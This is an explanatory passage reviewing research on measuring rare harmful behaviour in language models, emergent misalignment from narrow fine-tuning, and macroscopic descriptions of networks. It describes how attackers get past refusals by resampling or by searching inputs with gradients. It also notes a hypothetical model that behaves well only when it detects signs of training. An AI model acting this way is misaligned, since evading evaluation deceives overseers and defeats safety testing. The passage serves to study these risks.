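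Seeds also affect safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares groups of five models that differ only in the seed used for *fine-tuning*, a further round of training on a smaller data set. In the most extreme case, scores for a Llama model with a billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 on a test of harmfulness. Fine-tuning always made the models more harmful, so the average correctly predicted the direction of the change but not its exact size.

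Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less harmful can even depend on the test. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics problems became less harmful according to one benchmark and more harmful according to another.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

If a model fails in a certain way once in a million uses, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it. In a billion uses, the failure should appear about 1,000 times. Even if 10,000 tests show no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

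*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a small test by measuring probabilities instead of counting failures. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Even if every response in the test is harmless, some queries have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the researchers can use those queries to forecast how the risk will grow.

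The method relies on *extreme value theory*. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random numbers tends towards one of three families of distribution, much as a sum tends towards a Gaussian. Jones and colleagues assume that the quantity $-\ln(-\ln p)$, where $p$ is the elicitation probability, belongs to the Gumbel family, whose upper tail falls off exponentially. The highest probability among $n$ queries then follows roughly

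$$-\ln p_{\max}(n) = C\,n^{-k}.$$

They estimate $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test and extrapolate to larger $n$.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour with probability $10^{-6}$, and the worst of 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.7 for 10,000 and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

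The researchers tested this on several Claude models with automatically written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

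Ordinary queries are evidently a poor guide to extreme ones. Jones and colleagues also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, and this method underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. When predicting how many queries would exceed a given probability, the bell curve was off by an average of three to four orders of magnitude, compared with about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the tail method.

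Most of these tests used the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, because researchers can calculate it without generating many answers. In a smaller test with complete answers, the method predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of these predictions were correct. The largest extrapolation was to about 1,000 times as many queries, still far fewer than the billions that a popular model receives.

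A failure can also be likely across many queries even if each query is unlikely to cause one. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### Estimating rare outputs from inside a model

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a more tightly controlled problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random strings of tokens to transformers with one, two and four layers and always took the highest-scoring next token, so all the randomness came from the input. They tried to estimate how often a given token would score highest. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion samples, were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, but each estimate could use only about 65,000 samples.

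One approach is *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$ and $M(x)$ is the score of the target token, the new distribution is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{M(x)/T}.$$

This is a Gibbs distribution over inputs, with the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty. To correct for sampling from $q$ instead of $p$, each input that produces the target gets weight $p(x)/q(x)$, so an input that is a thousand times as common under $q$ as under $p$ gets weight 1/1000.

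The other approach uses activations and doesn't require finding any input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton split the final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and assume the parts are independent. They can then pair any first part with any second part, so 65,000 samples yield about 4.3 billion combinations. Their estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target token.

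The table shows the typical factors by which the estimates were wrong, calculated from the researchers' squared errors. The two importance-sampling methods differ in whether they choose each input token separately.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, tokens chosen separately | 4 | 6 | 7 |
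| Importance sampling, tokens chosen jointly | 6 | 6 | 5 |

These figures make all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have in a real application. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and gave an estimate of zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most severely for the rarest tokens.

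Parulekar and Liu propose a third method, adapted from statistical physics, which breaks a rare event into more common stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. Their sampler moves through possible activations with noisy gradient steps, like a particle that obeys the Langevin equation, and gradually raises the score that the target token must reach. Its estimates centred more closely on the true values than those from recombined activations, but were more scattered. Some were far too low because the fitted distribution of activations had the wrong tails.

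Importance sampling did better, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in activations because some inputs are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. It is still possible to estimate the probability of a particular code by treating the output as random. But real activations don't satisfy the independence assumption, and more samples improved the estimates only up to a point. The experiments also cover only single tokens in very small models, whereas most harmful behaviour would involve long texts or a series of actions.

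### Inputs that someone selects

A probability of one in a million depends on both the model and the distribution of inputs. A skilled attacker changes that distribution, much as a low $T$ does in the importance-sampling formula.

The amount of selection needed can be small. If one random input in a million meets some condition, about 20 well-informed yes-or-no choices are enough to meet it deliberately, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. The hard part is knowing which choices to make. Nobody can work them out for a cryptographic hash, but a language model's gradients often help. Wu and Hilton's joint sampling method borrows its search step from a known attack.

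A user can also get a different response by asking again. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model's decision to refuse or comply changed when only the sampling seed changed. The average rate was 7.8% at a temperature of 0, where the seed should make no difference, and 19.4% at a temperature of 1. If a request succeeds 5% of the time, 60 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success.

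Jones and colleagues' forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so they don't cover users who change tactics after a refusal. Developers can search for failures (*red-teaming*) and train the model on what they find, but Wu and Hilton cite evidence that protection against one search method generally works poorly against others. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss common ones if it covers the wrong inputs.

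Training also selects, so a reward model that looks accurate on random answers can still mislead the model that learns from it.

Wu and Hilton discuss a harder case, in which a model behaves well only while it sees signs that it is in training. More random tests of the same kind would not help, because they would all contain those signs.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code could also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Other researchers then produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow data sets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had failed to predict the result in a preregistered survey.

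The training data alone don't determine what a model learns. A model can fit examples of bad medical advice by giving bad advice only about medicine or by giving bad advice about everything. Soligo and colleagues found that models can learn either solution. Ordinary fine-tuning led to the general one, while learning the narrow one required adding a KL penalty. The general solution had a lower training loss and was more robust to perturbations.

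Part of this argument is about volume. If a solution tolerates larger changes to the network, the region around it is probably wider, and small differences in width multiply across many directions. A region that is 1% wider in each of 1,000 directions has about 21,000 times the volume. If training reached solutions roughly in proportion to their volume, it would almost always find the general solution.

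Robustness at one point does not measure the whole region's volume, and SGD does not sample strictly by volume. The general solution's lower loss could also explain the preference for it without entropy. The general solution has an advantage in both terms of the free-energy formula, so the result cannot show which one produces the preference. Soligo and colleagues also report that the general solution has more influence on text like the model's original training data. This suggests that the starting point of fine-tuning matters too, which a count of low-loss weights would not capture.

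In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative solutions by varying the learning schedule for one narrow data set. They found no strong run that behaved better on broad questions at a similar or lower training loss. We would expect this result from the volume argument, but the runs might all have missed a narrow solution for some other reason.

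Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that researchers can predict emergent misalignment from the original model. They calculated how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts were from the average activation for the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to produce more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set.

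To calculate that correlation, Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the harmfulness scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the best layer for each model, though many other layers showed the same pattern. The method therefore predicts which kinds of prompts are risky better than it predicts the answer to any one prompt.

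They also found that the form of the data matters as much as its subject. Presenting the same content as computer code instead of advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. This complicates the idea of a single general solution. Soligo and colleagues report that different fine-tuned models converge on the same direction in activation space for misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for data sets with similar formats. In the Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. But the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, essentially none, and removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its behaviour worse.

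In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round reproduced the effect. Only 40 safe examples then seemed to reverse it, and the model continued to behave well even during the second round of risky advice.

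The researchers later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a new round of risky advice could bring the misbehaviour back. They also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, which an earlier study had linked to the onset of misalignment and described as a phase transition. They saw one spike early in training, but behaviour did not change at that point, and the spike did not recur in later rounds.

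*An Emergent Mirage* mainly corrects the record on how easily further training can reverse emergent misalignment. It does not show that the effect is an illusion. The study used one base model, mainly one data set and eight test questions, so its own conclusions may not generalise either. The measurements are also fragile. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured effect changes substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

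## Is a macroscopic description an explanation, or are the circuits needed too?

An average can hide the failure a developer cares about, but a complete list of a model's weights doesn't explain the failure either. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out, researchers can read every parameter and activation of a language model and still be unable to predict its response to a new prompt. A useful description has to be much shorter than the list and still predict what the model will do. Researchers have a precise test for whether a macroscopic description is good enough, but they have mostly applied it to systems far simpler than a language model.

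### Gas molecules and neurons

Physics-minded theorists start from the success of thermodynamics. When a tyre bursts, the pressure explains why. Listing the positions of the air molecules would obscure the reason, because almost any arrangement at the same pressure would have burst the tyre. These theorists hope to find laws for neural networks like those of thermodynamics, and they see scaling laws as a first example. In their view, research on individual components often adds complexity instead of removing it. For example, researchers train further networks to break activations into recognisable concepts, and these networks produce millions of features that someone then has to interpret.

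Other researchers trace *circuits*, groups of components that together carry out a task. They reply that neurons specialise, unlike interchangeable oxygen molecules, as in the network that learned modular addition with trigonometry. Answering questions about one model's behaviour therefore requires knowing its mechanism. A variable averaged over millions of weights is unlikely to predict a failure triggered by a single odd sentence. Circuit researchers can also test their explanations by recording the activations of certain components on one prompt and inserting them while the model processes another. According to Quanta Magazine, this technique has helped to find where models store certain facts.

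*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes the difference between a gas and a network more generally. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as gases and crystals, order comes from many nearly identical parts that follow simple rules. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, take their structure from a complex environment and adapt each part individually. A knowledge-in system can still have macroscopic properties that make the details irrelevant, but anyone who claims to have found such a property has to identify both the property and the local mechanism behind it.

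Circuits are also hard to identify. Even with strong evidence that a model stores a fact in one place, researchers can sometimes change the fact by editing another. Quanta Magazine also describes models with several independent groups of components that do the same job, and models in which other parts take over when researchers switch one off. A correct diagram of one circuit may therefore fail to predict what happens when that circuit is removed. This redundancy gives some support to the physicists, because a function that survives changes in the components performing it may be a better variable than the components.

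### A test for macrostates

A third view is that macrostates are legitimate, but researchers have to discover them in the system rather than borrow them from physics. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore propose a procedure for this. Researchers start with the quantities they want to predict. If the past values of those quantities allow a better prediction than the present values alone, the description is incomplete, and researchers add variables until the past values no longer help. For example, a magnet's response to a field depends on the fields it was exposed to before, but a researcher who also measures its present magnetisation no longer needs that history to predict the response. Researchers then merge any states that lead to the same future.

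Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, state the test as an equation. If $X$ is the microstate and $Z$ is a macroscopic variable calculated from it, then $Z$ is *informationally closed* when

$$I(\text{past of } Z;\ \text{future of } Z) = I(\text{past of } X;\ \text{future of } Z).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information. The right side can never be smaller than the left, because $X$ determines $Z$. The two sides are equal if knowing every microscopic detail helps predict the future of $Z$ no better than knowing $Z$ alone. Rosas and colleagues compare such a level to software. The result of adding two numbers in a program depends on the numbers, not on the state of each electron in the chip.

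One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one of the $n$ molecules is picked at random and moves to the other chamber with probability $q$. If $z$ molecules are on the left, that number falls by one with probability $qz/n$ and rises by one with probability $q(n-z)/n$. These probabilities don't depend on which molecules are on the left, so the count $z$ passes the test.

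Now suppose the molecules specialise. Of 40 molecules, 20 always move when picked, and the other 20 move only one time in ten. If all the fast ones are on the left and all the slow ones on the right, the left-hand count falls with probability 50% and rises with probability 5%. If they swap sides, the probabilities swap too, although the count is still 20. The count alone therefore fails the test, but two counts, one for each kind of molecule, pass it. If every molecule moved at its own rate, an exact description might need all 40 positions. A macroscopic description is therefore still possible when the parts specialise, but choosing its variables requires knowing how the parts differ.

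The Hopfield network shows that this can work for neurons. Each neuron has its own connections, so the neurons aren't interchangeable. Yet the input to neuron $j$ depends only on the network's overlaps $Z^\mu$ with the stored patterns $p^\mu$:

$$h_j = \sum_\mu p^\mu_j Z^\mu.$$

If a network of 10,000 neurons stores five patterns, its overlaps with those patterns predict their own future values as well as all 10,000 neuron states could. The fraction of active neurons, a more obvious macroscopic variable, generally does not predict its own future this well. But to calculate the overlaps, one has to know which patterns the network stores.

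A variable can also pass the test without being useful. A constant passes because it predicts its own future perfectly, and pure noise passes because knowing the microstate's past doesn't help to predict it. Shalizi and Moore avoid such cases by starting from the quantities someone wants to predict. They also compare how efficiently different descriptions predict. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 (87%) are informative about its future at intervals of a millisecond. Specifying the exact microstate takes $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ bits, and only half of them are informative even at intervals of a nanosecond. Neither description is more objective, because they are used to answer different questions.

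The two activation measures in Song and colleagues' phase diagram fail the strict test. The full activations determine the next layer exactly, but the two measures leave most of a typical step unexplained. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is hard to apply to data from large systems, mainly because it requires working out which of the system's many possible pasts lead to the same future.

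### Pasts that imply the same future

Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Shalizi and Moore argue that good macrostates are exactly the causal states. For text, the microstate is the exact text so far, and a causal state is the set of all texts that give the same probabilities for every possible continuation.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a process that repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and then a random digit. Suppose an observer knows this rule but doesn't know at which point in the pattern they started watching.

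| Digits seen | What may come next in the pattern | Next digit | Next two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any of the three, equally likely | 0 or 1, 50% each | 01 or 10, 33% each; 00 or 11, 17% each |
| 1, then 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 0 or 1, 50% each | 01, 50%; 10 or 11, 25% each |
| 0, then 1 | The random digit | 0 or 1, 50% each | 00 or 10, 50% each |

All three pasts give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the digit after that. After at most three digits, the observer knows the position in the pattern. From then on, every past belongs to one of three causal states. A past of 3,000 digits contains 1,000 random digits, none of which affects the future.

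Until then, the observer has only a *belief state*, a probability for each position. After a single 1, the random digit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. When the next digit arrives, the observer can update these probabilities without looking back at earlier digits. The belief state therefore contains everything in the past that matters for the future. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that reinforcement-learning researchers reached the same idea in another way, when they defined a system's state by what it predicts.

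### Belief states in transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from simple hidden processes and used linear regression to look for belief states in the activations. In one process, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The regression found the same pattern in a plane within the network's 64-dimensional activations. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which text, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the regression had not imposed the pattern itself.

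A second process has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. The distances between the network's activations closely matched the distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network had retained information that would matter only for predicting later tokens. The full pattern appeared only in the combined activations of all the layers, not in any single layer.

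These processes had three to five hidden states and at most three kinds of token, and the study did not test how the network updates its beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes an attention-based algorithm for a restricted form of updating. Belief-state theory specifies the information a good predictor needs, but researchers still have to examine the mechanism to learn how a transformer computes it.

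*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later looked for belief states in ordinary language models. The researchers gave sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes to six open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They designed 30 of the processes themselves, so the models were unlikely to have seen those in training. As a model read a sequence, its predictions improved and then levelled off. A linear regression could then recover the belief state from the model's activations, with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

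Balcells and colleagues also edited the activations at the last ten positions to represent a different belief. This shifted the models' predictions towards those the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief produced no such shift. The result is stronger evidence than the regression alone, because it suggests the models use the information. But a belief state includes the next-token probabilities, so editing that part alone might have caused the whole effect. The researchers leave open whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions. They also selected processes that the models could predict well. For most types of process, regressions gave surprisingly high scores even on simpler sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before.

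Recovering a quantity from a model's activations by regression doesn't prove that the model uses it. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), researchers could read the belief state from a language model's earliest layers, but replacing the activations there did not have the expected effect. Balcells and colleagues found that later layers sometimes seemed to undo an early edit and restore the original prediction. Knowing where an intervention will work therefore requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

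The evidence is weaker for natural-looking text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used a language model to write a training corpus while pushing the model towards one of eight unrelated hidden concepts at each token. The hidden concept usually stayed the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. In a small transformer trained on this corpus, a regression recovered the correct beliefs about the hidden concept with an $R^2$ of 0.49. But the $R^2$ was 0.41 for a control model trained on text that jumped between the same concepts in any order, so a model can get most of the score without learning the ring.

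A second result was more specific to the ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each concept and checked how well the eight averages fitted a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best, but it did not in the control models.

Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary English, so researchers can't calculate the correct beliefs for comparison. Shai and colleagues expect the full belief state to need more dimensions than a model's vectors have. If so, a language model could represent it only in compressed form, and the theory doesn't yet specify what the model would discard.

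### When is an ability emergent?

Krakauer and colleagues apply a similar standard to claims that language models have emergent abilities. In the AI literature, the word often refers to a sudden or surprising improvement. In complexity science, it means that a system has acquired a new organisation with a simpler description, which predicts its behaviour without the microscopic details. The change doesn't have to be sudden. Krakauer and colleagues say that the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

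1. Scaling: adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
2. Criticality: a rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces one.
3. Compression: the system itself uses a compressed representation to work better or more efficiently.
4. Novel bases: the system develops a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
5. Generalisation: the system can use what it gained from one task to solve others.

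Most claims about language models rest on test scores, which can't show that a model has developed a new internal organisation. In one well-known case, accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 1% in a model with 6 billion parameters to 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Krakauer and colleagues object that a program can also start working suddenly when someone adds its last missing part. They also point out that "scale" combines billions of parameters with a vast body of text, so it is not a simple control parameter like temperature.

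Other claims concern abilities that nobody deliberately trained. The model may have memorised similar examples, or the training text may already contain most of the structure these abilities require. If language describes much of the world, it is less surprising that a model trained on language can do many things.

Krakauer and colleagues find the evidence for internal world models more promising. A transformer trained only on legal moves in the game Othello developed a representation of the board. But another study found that this representation was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb than to a compact model. Krakauer and colleagues also think there is only weak evidence that the network relied on it. They are more convinced by unpublished work on an image network whose weight structure changed at the same point as its performance.

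Krakauer and colleagues' standard resembles the closure test, since they ask for a few variables that predict behaviour without reference to individual weights. The experiments by Balcells and colleagues come closer to meeting it than a test score does, because they identify and change such a variable, though only for artificial sequences. But the five conditions are not a precise test. Krakauer and colleagues don't say how many must hold or how strongly, so two researchers could reach different verdicts on the same ability. They also have no theory of which tasks need a new internal organisation and which need only a larger model.

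### Why does a model repeat a phrase?

The macroscopic explanation comes from the Pythia experiments by Nakaishi and colleagues, in which repetition took over as the sampling temperature fell below about 1. A developer can use the temperature to predict how common loops will be across many texts, and can raise it to reduce them, but this also makes the rest of the text more random. The temperature doesn't predict which phrase a particular text will repeat.

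A circuit explanation of repetition loops might start with induction heads, which copy earlier phrases, so each repetition could encourage the next. If this is the cause, the phrase should already be in the text before the loop starts, and switching off the heads should reduce loops at the same temperature. Switching them off could also stop the model from copying a name correctly, and other components might take over their function.

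A simplified calculation shows how the two explanations fit together. Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token phrase, and at every step the copied token scores 4 higher than the only other likely token. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the copied token 98.2% of the time, so it has an 83% chance of completing another repetition. On average, it repeats the phrase five more times. At a temperature of 0.5, it repeats the phrase about 300 more times on average.

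If researchers weakened the copying heads enough to halve the gap from 4 to 2, the average at a temperature of 0.5 would fall back to five. Doubling the temperature would have the same effect on the loop, which depends only on the gap divided by the temperature. But temperature affects everything the model writes, while a precise change to the heads would affect only copying.

In this example, the length of the phrase, the model's position in it, the gap and the temperature form a closed description of the loop, so knowing the words or the text before them doesn't improve the forecast. In a real model, the gap might grow with each repetition. Researchers would then have to add the number of repetitions so far and check whether anything else improved the forecast. If the activity of the induction heads did, it would belong in the macroscopic description too. A developer could then weaken copying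 only when a long loop was likely. These variables describe only a loop that has already begun, so researchers would need others to predict which texts fall into one.
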